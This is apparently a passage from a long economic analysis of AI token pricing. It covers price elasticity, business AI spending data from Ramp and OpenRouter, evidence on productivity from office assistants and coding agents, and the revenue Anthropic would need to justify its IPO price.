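### Why more use can bring in less money

Suppose a supplier sells 100 million tokens at $10 per million, for $1,000. If it cuts the price by 20%, to $8, it has to sell 125 million tokens to bring in the same amount, so revenue rises only if use grows by more than 25%. To keep revenue the same, use has to double after a 50% cut and grow fivefold after an 80% cut.

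Price elasticity measures how strongly use responds to price. For small changes, it is the percentage change in quantity divided by the percentage change in price. For large changes, a formula with logarithms works better:

elasticity = ln(new quantity / old quantity) / ln(new price / old price)

Elasticity is normally negative because people buy more when the price falls, though many writers drop the minus sign. At −1, use grows just enough to keep revenue flat. A price cut reduces revenue if elasticity is between 0 and −1 and raises it if elasticity is below −1.

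AI optimists often appeal to the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that coal consumption had soared after Watt's steam engine reduced the coal needed for each task (Fortune, 2026). But he was describing how much coal people burned, not how much money coal owners made. *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (Tunguz, 2026) gives contrasting examples. The volume of lighting rose 25,000-fold while revenue from it stayed flat as a share of the economy, whereas total spending on copper grew.

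Coal in this analogy is also more like computing power than tokens. Efficient engines raised demand for coal by making mechanical work cheaper, just as efficient models raise demand for chips by making tokens cheaper. *Elastic Expectations* (Flight, 2026), a note from the trading firm Citadel Securities, found that rents for AI chips had recovered from a June low while token prices kept falling. Tunguz reports that rents at specialised cloud companies rose 48% in a year. Higher rents benefit chip owners but hurt model developers that rent chips and earn less for each token.

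### What happened in October

Kharazian reported in November that the average price per million tokens had fallen 21% in a month, while AI spending by Ramp's customers rose 1.65% in October. Together, these figures imply that token use rose about 29% (1.0165 / 0.79 = 1.29). The apparent elasticity is ln 1.29 / ln 0.79, or about −1.07, meaning that the growth in use slightly more than offset the fall in price.

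The spending and price figures may not cover the same purchases. Ramp's measure of AI spending includes subscriptions and rented chips, and a $20 seat still costs $20 when tokens get cheaper. Spending on tokens alone rose 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. Those figures give elasticities of −1.09 and −1.02 when combined with the same average price, so the mismatch probably matters little here.

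A bigger problem is that the average price can fall without any supplier cutting its prices. Suppose a company buys 10 million tokens for its coding agents at $1 per million, then adds a customer-service chatbot that uses 10 million tokens from a cheaper model at $0.20 per million. Its usage doubles, its bill rises from $10 to $12, and its average price falls 40%. The formula gives an elasticity of −1.4, although the company never responded to a price change. Cached input can also lower the average price, since Tunguz notes that it can cost 90% less than other tokens. An agent that resends a long history uses a lot of cached input, so longer tasks can lower the average price while raising the bill.

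Better models and new users also increase demand, regardless of price. Suppose a 20% price cut alone would raise use by 20%, too little to keep revenue flat. If new kinds of work double use at the same time, total use rises 2.4-fold and the apparent elasticity is −3.9. If new work adds only 5%, the apparent elasticity is about −1.0. Customers respond to the price cut the same way in both cases. Price cuts alone could therefore reduce revenue even with October's apparent elasticity of −1.07.

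### The longer record

Ramp's average price fell 41%, from a peak of $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to $0.68 by early September, according to its *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. If prices kept falling at that pace, use would have to grow about fourfold a year for revenue to grow 42% a year, as Anthropic's IPO price requires under the base assumptions.

The level of prices is less certain than their direction. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Ramp put Anthropic's average price at $0.90 in early September. An index from the data company Ornn showed it above $1.70 in mid-September and at $0.83 in October, 许 reports.

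The table compares price and use over longer and shorter periods. The OpenRouter figures come from EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) and cover paid use only.

| Data | Period | Average price | Tokens | Spending | Apparent elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp, as given by Tunguz | Up to November 2026 | −43% | 11.1 times | 4.7 times | −4.3 |
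| OpenRouter | Early January to mid-November 2026 | −83% | 44 times | 7.6 times | −2.2 |
| Ramp | October 2026 | −21% | +29% | +1.65% | −1.07 |
| OpenRouter | Four weeks to mid-November, against the previous four | −28% | +39% | About 0% | −1.0 |

Tunguz's figures in the first row are inconsistent. Buying 11.1 times as many tokens at 57% of the old price would raise spending 6.3-fold, not 4.7-fold. The volume and spending figures imply that the price fell 58%, which would make the apparent elasticity −2.8. A longer comparison in the same article, starting in January 2025, has the same problem. Buying 84.8 times as many tokens at 0.46 times the price would raise spending 39-fold, but the reported increase is 28.8-fold. Reported spending is about 26% below the calculated amount in both cases, so a mismatch in the most recent data could explain both errors.

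Tunguz contrasts the 4.7-fold rise in spending by Ramp's customers with Anthropic's sales, which grew 13.6-fold to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Part of the gap arises because Ramp's card payments exclude direct contracts and the cloud marketplaces that supply nearly half of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic's figure also covers only the first half of the year, before spending slowed. Tunguz argues that demand for Anthropic's models must be elastic because the company's quarterly growth jumped from 48% to 132% after Opus 4.5 reduced the cost per task in November 2025. But coding agents became good enough for everyday work at about that time, so customers may have been responding to quality as much as price.

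OpenRouter's estimate of elasticity fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth. The latest estimate is close to one, and *Chart of the Day* (Kedrosky, 2026) is wrong to describe it as falling "ever closer to zero". If elasticity were zero, customers would have bought no extra tokens in the latest four weeks, and spending would have dropped 28% instead of staying flat. The fall from 5.5 does not prove that customers now care less about price, because new kinds of work may be adding less to demand than they did in spring.

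OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who can switch models easily, and its data leave out subscriptions. But Google's volumes show a similar trend. *Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) reports that they have grown 330-fold in two years while prices fell almost as fast, and concludes that cheaper tokens alone don't increase AI revenue.

### The slowdown from August to October

Among the top 1% of Ramp's customers, median monthly spending fell from $7,976 per employee in July to $7,205 in August. Token spending by all customers was almost flat in August and September, and its early October record was only 1.5% above August's peak. If October's 1.65% increase were repeated every month, spending would grow 22% in a year, about half the growth that Anthropic's IPO price requires.

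Kharazian thinks these figures weaken the case for AI companies. The companies depend on a few heavy spenders, and much of the growth in use was in cheaper models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet. The share of tokens from frontier models, the most capable ones, fell from 53% in August to 45% in early September. Some businesses told Ramp that they had made a cheaper model the default for all staff.

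Kharazian also pointed to weak demand for Fable 5, Anthropic's best and most expensive model when it came out in July. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis* reported that Fable 5 made up 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic in its first month and 11.4% of what they spent, and called this a new upper bound on what businesses will pay. One month was too short to establish a limit, since companies need time to test a new model. By October, frontier models' share of spending was rising again, from 67.7% to 69.5%.

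August may also have been better than it looked. Kharazian acknowledges that many engineers take holidays then, and Ramp's newest figures can change as late transactions arrive. Ramp first put July's spending in the top 1% at about $7,400 per employee and later raised it to nearly $8,000. Spending rose 9% to $10,200 in October, which implies about $9,400 in September, yet an October report still put these firms' spending below July's level. Ramp had probably revised September upwards too.

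July's rise in spending is also weak evidence for the optimistic view that demand is elastic. Flight, which tentatively drew that conclusion, calculated that spending per employee in the top 1% rose 49% in July, while token prices had fallen 40% since the end of June. But if July's figure was $7,400, June's was only about $5,000, far below the $7,500 that Ramp had published in June. Much of the July increase was therefore a recovery from a weak month or a product of revised data.

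Growth probably slowed more among Ramp's customers than in the market as a whole. Anthropic's run rate grew by a quarter between the end of July and the end of October, while its token sales to Ramp's customers barely grew. But OpenAI's flat revenue in October and November suggests that the slowdown extended well beyond companies that pay by card.

Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo, changed his mind within months. In June, Slok (2026) wrote in *Cheaper Tokens, Bigger Bills* that he saw the "Jevons paradox in action", because an index of spending on language models had doubled since late 2025 even though the price of a token had fallen more than 90% since 2023. The price comparison starts about two years earlier, so it exaggerates how far prices fell while spending doubled. By October, Apollo's *Slowing Token Spend Shows Compute Demand Isn’t Unlimited* argued that the appetite for computing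 may exist only when computing is "effectively free".

According to 许, Slok also described demand as highly sensitive to price. If so, a supplier could increase revenue by cutting prices, because use would grow by more than enough to make up for the cut, but it would have difficulty raising them. Suppliers would have a much worse problem if customers wanted huge numbers of tokens only when they cost almost nothing, because use could keep growing while revenue disappeared. An apparent elasticity near −1 doesn't establish either kind of demand.

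### What pushes prices down

Suppliers cut prices partly because a cut can raise one company's revenue even when it lowers the whole market's. In late July, OpenAI reduced the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80% and also discounted Terra. During the discount period, daily use on OpenRouter rose 13.8-fold for Luna and 5.6-fold for Terra, but only 1.1-fold for Sol, which stayed at its list price, according to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. If Luna's discount on OpenRouter was the full 80%, revenue from it rose about 2.8-fold. But OpenAI gained most of its extra share from other developers, whose customers had moved to a cheaper product, so some of its new revenue replaced a larger amount that competitors had been earning.

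Competitors then have a strong reason to respond. Less than two weeks after OpenAI's cuts, Anthropic scrapped a plan to raise Sonnet 5's price from $2 to $3 per million input tokens and from $10 to $15 per million output tokens, The Stack reported. Anthropic's commercial chief, Paul Smith, still insisted in an interview that he had no interest in buying market share with lower prices, according to 鲍 (2026), in *Anthropic：我们不打价格战，只做值钱的生意*. Days later, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at an unchanged list price but made cached input 75% cheaper. It estimated that this would reduce the cost of typical work by about 25%, so cached input had made up about a third of the bill.

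According to Nolan, new model prices and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, leaving it at $17.0 billion instead of $17.6 billion. This reduced its average price by only about 3%. In Ramp's data, the amount Anthropic's customers paid per token fell much more, by 22%, between 1 August and early September. Most of that fall probably came from customers choosing cheaper models and using more cached input.

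The price cuts cost Anthropic less than $600 million in the quarter, because some of the extra use would not have happened at the old prices. But Fable 5.1 and the cheaper Opus 5.5 arrived only in September, so their effect on a full quarter will be larger.

Developers can afford some of these price cuts because they have made their models cheaper to run. According to Tunguz, they use smaller models, reuse past answers and send easy questions to a less powerful model. A developer that might lose customers over a small price difference has to pass on much of the savings rather than keep them as profit.

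Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, add to the pressure on prices even though few of Ramp's customers seem to use them. Only 3.6% of businesses in Ramp's data used platforms that offer such models in August, and the share using the models themselves is probably lower because those platforms also sell closed models. But a credible alternative helps customers negotiate even if they don't switch. 许 notes that OpenAI's July price cuts came three days after the Chinese developer Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3. The timing could be a coincidence. K3 has since become easier for large companies to buy. Amazon's cloud has offered it alongside Claude since 18 September, according to 陈 (2026), in *硅谷最牛兄妹档还在讲着最昂贵的故事*.

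SpaceXAI, another American competitor and the maker of the Grok models, is growing faster. The share of Ramp's customers paying the company rose by 2.2 percentage points in October to 6.3%. Kharazian expects SpaceXAI to put further pressure on OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices.

### What holds prices up

Evans writes in *Ways to think about token pricing* that the price of a token lies somewhere between what it costs to produce and what it is worth to the buyer. For some tasks a small, old model works well enough, so competition can push the price close to cost. For other tasks, a better answer is worth far more than the extra tokens cost.

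Prices therefore fall most steeply for abilities that are no longer new. Wing VC's *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?* shows the launch price of OpenAI's flagship models falling from $30 per million tokens for GPT-4 to $1.25 for GPT-5, then rising to around $5 for GPT-5.5. Tunguz reported in an earlier article that Fable 5 launched at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5. A developer can keep charging such prices only while its best model is clearly ahead, and each new competitor shortens that period.

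Customers also care about the cost of a finished job, which depends on how many tokens it uses. If the price per token halves but an agent uses three times as many tokens to check its work, the job costs 50% more. Wing VC, citing OpenRouter data, found that prompts became four times longer between late 2023 and late 2025. Per-token price indices can therefore exaggerate how much cheaper AI has become, or understate it when a better model needs fewer attempts.

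Shortages of computing power could support prices too. Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing roughly tenfold a year, plausibly faster than supply, though it called its estimates highly uncertain. A shortage would make the best models more expensive for customers willing to pay. Higher prices would help developers' profits only if the developers had secured computing power at lower prices.

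### Whether new uses can restore growth

Spending could accelerate again without customers becoming more sensitive to price if a new kind of use raises the amount they want at every price, as coding agents did in early 2026. Tunguz compares AI to computer processors, where older chips became cheap but each new generation increased total spending.

Smith says almost all of Anthropic's customers first let employees experiment freely, then control budgets more tightly, but their spending continues to grow. He also argues that most potential uses remain undeveloped because 98% of people in large companies aren't software engineers. Smith is paid to sell Claude, but Anthropic's very high revenue retention supports his claim about existing customers. His argument about undeveloped uses is more speculative. He says that finance and legal teams need more custom connections and outside help than programmers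 did, which will slow adoption.

New uses such as customer support may also bring in less money per token. According to 许, Goldman Sachs estimated in September that total token demand had grown about 18-fold since December, but that demand for high-margin frontier models had grown only half as fast.

Customers also respond differently to lower prices. In OpenRouter's data, large companies tended to keep the savings, while growing companies with products built around AI tended to expand their use, according to 中财网's *AI用量暴增支出却近乎停滞 效率悖论考验AI投资回报* (2026). Many of these growing companies depend on investors. Apollo's *Circularity in AI Shows Up in Token Spending Too* reports that 80% of the top 1% of AI spenders in Ramp's data have venture capital backing, compared with 13% of median spenders. Price cuts therefore seem to increase use mainly among customers with the least secure budgets, rather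 than among the established businesses that AI companies need for lasting growth.

Slok thinks the price users will accept depends on whether they can turn tokens into higher sales, better margins or real savings. In October he saw no such gains on a large scale, though he didn't rule them out.

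## What customers gain from their spending

A company won't keep paying more for AI than it gains from using it, so customers' gains limit what suppliers can charge. Prices normally settle below that limit because suppliers compete and because a customer that paid its entire gain to the supplier would have no reason to buy.

### From saved time to profit

Most estimates of what AI is worth begin with hours saved. Those hours raise profit only if employees use them for something the company values, and the company either sells the extra output or gets by with fewer staff. The company must then subtract the cost of the AI and of reorganising work around it.

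A hypothetical department has 1,000 employees, who each cost $90,000 a year and work 1,800 hours, or $50 an hour. AI saves each employee two hours a week over 45 working weeks. Training, checking the AI's work and changing procedures cost the department $900,000 a year.

| | All saved time used productively | A third used productively |
|---|---|---|
| Hours saved per year | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Hours used productively | 90,000 | 30,000 |
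| Value at $50 an hour | $4.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Training, checking and new procedures | $0.9 million | $0.9 million |
| Left to pay for AI | $3.6 million | $0.6 million |
| Break-even AI spending per employee | $300 a month | $50 a month |

The break-even price falls by five sixths when productive time falls by only two thirds, because the costs of training and new procedures stay the same. A $25 chatbot licence is worth buying in both cases, but spending $801 per employee per month, as the top 10% of Ramp's customers do, would lose money in both. To cover that spending, employees would have to use 4.7 of the hours they save each week productively. If they wasted two thirds of the time saved, AI would have to save them 14 hours a week.

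An hour saved with AI isn't always worth what the company pays for it. A salesperson might use it to win a large order, while a clerk who has run out of invoices might add nothing. AI also changes which tasks people take on, so METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI as well as how much faster they worked. For example, a researcher might use AI to spend an hour building an interactive chart that would have taken a week by hand. That doesn't make the chart worth a week's pay, because the researcher might never have made it without AI.

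### Office assistants

The best evidence on time saved in ordinary office work comes from *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), which reports a six-month trial of Microsoft's Copilot with 7,137 workers at 66 companies. The researchers chose at random who got Copilot in their email, meeting and writing programs, so the results don't depend on keen employees volunteering. In the second half of the trial, the 80% who used it spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside regular hours.

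If the other 20% saved nothing, each licence saved 1.6 hours a week on average. At $50 an hour, that is worth $3,600 a year, ten times Copilot's original list price of $360. A company would recover the licence fee if employees used a tenth of the saved time productively.

The trial gives less reason to expect a large profit. The researchers detected no change in how many tasks workers did or in the mix of tasks. Some of the gain apparently went to employees as free evenings, which help an employer only indirectly, for example if fewer people resign. But a company can't easily redesign a procedure around a tool that only part of the team has, so organisation-wide use might achieve more. The paper first appeared in April 2025, so the workers used models older than today's agents.

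### Coding agents

Coding agents cost far more than office assistants, and estimates of their benefit have changed as the tools have. In an early experiment by GitHub with 95 developers, those who had its Copilot coding tool finished a task 55% faster. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, notes that this much-repeated figure came from a two-hour exercise, and a field experiment at three organisations found a gain about half as large.

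METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. It began a new trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, again deciding at random whether a developer could use AI on each task. METR (2026) reported that AI now cut task time by 18% for returning developers and by 4% for new recruits, though both results could be due to chance. The true gain is probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

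Company records avoid this problem, but they lack random assignment. In early 2026, Microsoft's engineers had access to two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and Microsoft's own Copilot CLI. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) predicted how many pull requests engineers who used the agents in the week of 5 January would have merged without them, based on colleagues who never used them. Over nearly four months, the users merged 24% more than predicted, and the gain didn't clearly fade. The researchers found no effect when they repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened three months earlier, so the users hadn't already been exceeding predictions before the rollout.

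All three researchers work for Microsoft, and they acknowledge that a merged pull request isn't the same as the value it delivers. Engineers who used only Claude Code merged 11% more pull requests in weeks when they used it, compared with 25% for those who used only Copilot CLI, perhaps because the two groups did different work. Despite the gain from Claude Code, Microsoft announced soon after the study period that it would end most engineers' licences for the tool.

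A fuller record of costs comes from a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44. The main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Other methods gave estimates as low as 14%, which could be due to chance.

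Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. Huxiu puts the average US software engineer's pay at about $16,000 a month, so the spending would pay for itself if it made a developer's work about 5% more valuable. Even the estimated 14% increase in pull requests would cover the cost of the tokens if the extra pull requests were as useful as the old ones.

Any gain would also have to outweigh the added work for reviewers, who each handled twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68% as the company relied more on automated review. Developers didn't have to undo changes more often, but He and colleagues couldn't measure how much the added code accomplished.

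Most companies will probably gain less, since this company set no limit on tokens and was unusually enthusiastic about AI. Output rose 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but only about 12% in older ones, an increase small enough that it could be due to chance. That is discouraging for AI sales to banks and insurers, which run a lot of old software. The heaviest AI users roughly tripled their output, while the lightest gained nothing. Suppliers could cite this as a reason for customers to use more AI, but it may be that developers use more AI when they have more work to do.

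Newer models didn't clearly help either. AI users' lead over non-users did not grow after any of three major model releases, although the comparison is imprecise because so few developers still worked without AI by then. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) reports a similar finding. If customers reach the same conclusion, suppliers will struggle to charge extra for their best models.

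Faster coding also speeds up only part of a software project. Code-related tasks take 30% to 40% of project time, according to *Empirical Insights from AI-Powered Software Engineering in Practice* (2026), which surveyed engineers using Claude Code. If coding takes 35% of the time and AI halves it, the project takes 17.5% less time. Even if AI made coding instant, the project would still take 65% as long as before.

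### A large job for $120,000

Some projects seem to return far more than they cost. In 2026, GitHub moved the software that runs its Copilot agent from the programming language TypeScript to Rust, producing more than 800,000 lines of code. The work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, and GitHub kept releasing new versions throughout, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). Headlines attributed the work to one engineer and $120,000 in tokens, according to Jovanović's *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026). If five engineers would have needed a year to do it by hand (an invented estimate), their pay alone would have been $960,000.

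That comparison probably overstates the gain. According to GitHub's own account, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026), a rewrite this size wasn't affordable before agents. Without them, GitHub would have kept the old program and spent nothing. The rewrite was therefore worth less to GitHub than it would have cost by hand, and possibly much less. The $120,000 also excludes pay for the people who directed, tested and reviewed the work.

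A similar rewrite of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, used tokens worth an estimated $165,000. The new version starts 10% faster on Linux, but otherwise "barely anyone noticed", according to Willison (2026). That is a success for a rewrite, since users would have noticed faults, but it makes the benefit hard to put a dollar value on.

One case can't show how often such projects succeed. Companies publicise the ones that go well, and GitHub belongs to Microsoft, which sells the agent that did the work. A rewrite also suits agents unusually well because the old program defines what the new one must do and automated tests can check the result, while most office work has no such reference. Even if GitHub gained a great deal, the project brought the model suppliers at most $120,000 in one-time revenue.

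### What executives report

Executives should be able to see whether saved time is adding much to profit. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives in four countries between November 2025 and January 2026. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study, *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), 89% reported that AI had no effect on labour productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported none on employment. The average productivity gain was 0.29%. Over the next three years, executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%.

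Light use explains some of this. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Working twice as fast during that time would save only 1.5 hours, or less than 4% of a 40-hour week. Coding agents also weren't good enough for everyday work during most of the three years.

For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 US finance chiefs near the end of 2025 and measured AI's effect on productivity in two ways. They asked directly how much AI had changed output per worker. They also asked how much AI had changed revenue and employment, and subtracted the employment change from the revenue change. The directly reported averages in the table come from the study's supplement, *AI Survey Appendix*.

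| Productivity gain from AI | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Implied by revenue and employment | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Reported directly | 1.8% | 3.0% |

The finance chiefs thus believed that workers had gained three times as much in 2025 as their own revenue and staffing answers implied.

Their forecast for 2026 gives a rough limit on what a typical firm could spend. A firm with the survey's median revenue of $46 million and median staff of 118 takes in about $390,000 per employee a year, so a 1.8% gain is worth about $7,000 per employee a year. If 30% of that were left after other costs (an invented share), the firm could spend up to $175 per employee per month on AI without losing money. The median firm planned to spend $35,000 in 2026, or about $25 per employee per month.

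Typical firms seem able to afford more AI but may have little reason to buy more. Baslandze and colleagues found that firms that invested in AI gained more than firms that didn't, but among those that invested, spending more added only modestly to productivity.

In McKinsey's 2026 survey, Tinkoff and colleagues found that 80% of respondents thought AI had made them personally more productive, while 37% credited it with any operating profit and 6% reported a large effect on profit. Neither profit figure had changed since 2025, although more companies were scaling AI.

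The invented department shows how most people can feel more productive while few companies see a large profit. Suppose the department is a whole company with an operating profit of $30 million, and it spends $300,000 a year on $25 licences for all its employees. If they use all the time they save, profit rises by $3.3 million, or 11%, which is above McKinsey's 5% threshold for a large effect. If they use a third of it, profit rises by $300,000, or 1%, which would be easy to miss in a year's normal variation.

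Companies do seem to differ in how they use the time saved. Nearly three quarters of the respondents reporting large gains said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned work because of AI, compared with a quarter of the others. But only 92 respondents reported large gains, and successful companies may find it easier to reorganise. Those reporting large gains were also about three times as likely as the others to say that costs had limited their use of coding agents. They would probably buy more if prices fell, but that is not evidence that they would accept higher prices.

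Customers also report savings in business functions that so far bring AI suppliers little revenue. Respondents to Tinkoff and colleagues' survey most often reported lower costs in supply chain management, service operations and manufacturing, and higher revenue in marketing and sales. Among Ramp's customers, engineering teams do most of the AI spending.

### Where the money comes from

Companies can pay for AI by cutting other software, employing fewer people or increasing their budgets. Menlo Ventures attributes 55% to new budgets, but describes this once as a share of all AI spending and once as a share of the past year's increase. Menlo estimates that spending rose from $33 billion to $177 billion in that year, so new money comes to $97 billion if the 55% applies to all spending and $79 billion if it applies only to the increase. Menlo, which invests in AI, concludes that AI is expanding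 the software market more than displacing existing products.

AI spending is also hardest to justify when it adds to a company's budget. A company that cancels a $1 million software contract and spends the money on AI is no worse off if the AI does the same job. If it instead adds $1 million to its budget, it needs $1 million in extra profit to cover the cost, or its shareholders bear the loss. A high share of new money therefore shows that customers are hopeful, but that spending is vulnerable to cuts if the gains don't arrive.

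Existing technology budgets could fund more AI spending. In McKinsey's survey, 28% of respondents said that AI took more than 10% of their organisation's technology budget. Companies that build software with coding agents instead of buying it free some of that budget. Michael Chui of McKinsey says companies increasingly treat chatbots as a necessary cost of doing business, like office software. That would make AI companies' revenue more dependable, but office software costs much less per employee than the heaviest AI users spend.

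Companies spend much more on wages, which AI has barely reduced. The finance chiefs' answers imply that AI will cut US employment by about 502,000 jobs in 2026, less than 0.4% of the total, with a margin of error from 262,000 to 741,000. At $90,000 per job, as in the invented department, that would save about $45 billion a year, a quarter of Menlo Ventures' estimate of worldwide AI spending. The saving would probably be smaller, because many of the jobs at risk are clerical and cost less. Small firms expected AI to increase their staff slightly.

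### Late returns or small ones

Baslandze and colleagues think the returns are mostly delayed. They compare AI with computers, which the economist Robert Solow said in 1987 were everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Companies pay for experiments, training and reorganisation straight away, but the extra revenue comes later. As evidence, the researchers note that the productivity gains finance chiefs reported for 2025 closely match the gains implied by the finance chiefs' revenue and employment forecasts for 2026.

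One of the two matching figures is a forecast by the same executives. Executives have overestimated AI's effects before. Far fewer companies cut staff in the year to mid-2026 than had expected to. The argument will be much stronger if actual revenue and staffing figures for 2026 show a gain near 1.8%.

The evidence from the software company with the doubling target is mixed. The company took ten months to reach the target, and developers who had used AI more gained more. But time alone didn't bring large improvements. The average gain was 32% three months after a developer started using AI, 27% after six and 41% after nine.

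The comparison with computers is also imperfect because most companies rent AI by subscription, whereas in the 1990s they had to buy and install expensive equipment. That investment supplied roughly half of the productivity gain at the time, while additional capital per worker accounts for only about 15% of the gain that finance chiefs expect from AI. With less to install, returns should arrive sooner, unless most of the delay comes from reorganising work.

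Any disappointing result can be explained as a delay if nobody says how long the delay should last. McKinsey's 37% figure has been flat for only a year, which means little if AI takes decades to pay off, as computers did. But progress that slow would hurt investors who bought Anthropic shares at a price that requires 42% annual growth until 2031.

Competition can also pass customers' gains on to their own buyers, so even large gains may never appear in the customers' profits. Suppose several accounting firms each save $3.6 million a year with AI. One cuts its fees to win clients, the others follow, and each ends up giving up $3 million in fees. Each firm is only $600,000 better off before it pays for the AI. Yet any firm that stopped using AI would return to its old costs while still charging the new, lower fees, so each would still pay up to $3.6 million to keep it.

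If companies make large gains from AI but pass them on through lower prices, their profits would barely change, just as if the gains were small. AI suppliers would do far better with the large gains. There is little direct evidence that companies pass the gains on, and the executives' answers fit small gains better. A company that had cut its prices after a large saving should still have noticed more output per worker, but 89% of those surveyed noticed no change. However, that survey closed in January 2026, before most of the year's growth in the use of agents.

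## How much usage and how many contracts would be enough

Under the base assumptions, someone who bought Anthropic's shares at $83 needs the company's annual revenue to reach about $387 billion by 2031. The required revenue rises to about $452 billion at the first-day close, which Stan reported as just over $97, and to $567 billion at the 3 December price. The numbers of employees and contracts Anthropic needs rise in the same proportion.

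### From revenue to employees

A supplier's revenue from businesses is the product of three numbers:

business revenue = employees covered × yearly AI spending per employee × the supplier's share

An employee is covered if their employer pays for AI, even if they never use it. If companies that together employ 10 million people spend $1,000 per employee a year on AI, and one supplier gets 40% of the money, its annual revenue from them is 10 million × $1,000 × 0.4, or $4 billion. The number of covered employees a supplier needs is its annual revenue target ÷ (annual spending per employee × the supplier's share).

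The table uses the October spending levels that Kharazian reported for Ramp's customers. The first two columns of results assume that all $387 billion comes from businesses, and the last assumes that 80% does.

| Monthly AI spending per employee | Employees needed if Anthropic gets every dollar | With a 40% share | With a 40% share and 80% of revenue from businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16.32 (median firm) | 2.0 billion | 4.9 billion | 4.0 billion |
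| $801 (top 10%) | 40 million | 101 million | 81 million |
| $10,200 (median firm within the top 1%) | 3.2 million | 7.9 million | 6.3 million |

With a 40% share, Anthropic can't reach the target at the median firm's spending per employee, because the world has only about 3.6 billion workers, including farmers and street traders. At the top 10%'s rate, it needs customers with a total of 101 million employees, nearly two thirds of the roughly 160 million people who work in the United States. That number equals about one in five of Microsoft's 470 million commercial seats, which are a closer comparison because those employers already buy office software for their staff.

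PitchBook put the business share of Anthropic's revenue at 80% in June. Using InterCapital's figure of about 85% instead would raise the 81 million to 86 million. Either share lowers the business target only if consumers supply the rest of the revenue. At 80%, consumers would have to pay $77 billion a year, equal to 322 million subscriptions at $20 a month. OpenAI, which has a much larger consumer business than Anthropic, has a little over 100 million paying users.

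The 40% share is less certain. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, it comes from a November 2025 survey of 495 US decision-makers by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. The survey put Anthropic's share of business spending on language models at 40%, up from 12% in 2023. Ramp's $801 also includes spending on rented chips and other AI products, and Anthropic probably gets a smaller share of that.

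Anthropic's revenue provides a rough check on its share of business AI spending. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, calculates that Anthropic's run rate was about $71 billion at the end of September. If businesses supplied 80% to 85% of that, Anthropic got about a third of the $177 billion that Menlo estimates businesses were spending on AI. With a one-third share, it would need 121 million employees at the top 10%'s rate instead of 101 million.

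Most companies wouldn't have to spend like the top 10%, because a few heavy spenders can raise the average a lot. In the earlier example of 1,000 equal-sized firms with the spending pattern of Ramp's customers, the average is $189 a month. If employers spent an average of that much per seat across all 470 million Microsoft seats, a 40% share would bring Anthropic $426 billion a year, more than the target.

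But heavy spenders are much rarer in the wider economy than among Ramp's customers, many of which are technology start-ups. If they were a tenth as common, average spending would be $34 a month and total spending $189 billion a year, close to Menlo's estimate of what businesses spend now. On this rough model, Anthropic could reach its target if heavy spending became about as common everywhere as it is among Ramp's customers.

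Spending $801 a month also requires giving AI a lot of work. At $2 per agent task, it pays for 400 tasks a month, or 20 per working day. If an employee takes five minutes to check each result, checking takes an hour and 40 minutes a day. If the price per task halves, the employer has to run 40 tasks a day to spend the same amount, and checking takes more than three hours. Spending at this level across a whole workforce therefore depends on longer tasks, more expensive ones, or agents whose work people don't have to check.

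### Wages and software budgets

With a 40% share of business spending on AI, Anthropic would reach $387 billion in annual revenue only if businesses spent $968 billion a year. The research firm Gartner forecast in early 2026 that worldwide software spending would be about $1.43 trillion that year, and US employers pay roughly $13 trillion a year in wages and salaries. *Anthropic’s IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus cites a larger figure for comparison, the more than $40 trillion in economic value that knowledge workers generate each year.

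| Yearly amount | Anthropic's $387 billion as a share | Business AI spending of $968 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Software spending worldwide, $1.43 trillion | 27% | 68% |
| US wages and salaries, $13 trillion | 3% | 7% |
| Value generated by knowledge workers, $40 trillion | 1% | 2.4% |

Most of this money can't come from software budgets at their present size, because companies still have to pay for databases, payroll systems and other software. Gartner expected software spending to grow by nearly 15% in 2026. If software spending doubled by 2031, the 68% would fall to about a third, but part of that growth would be spending on AI.

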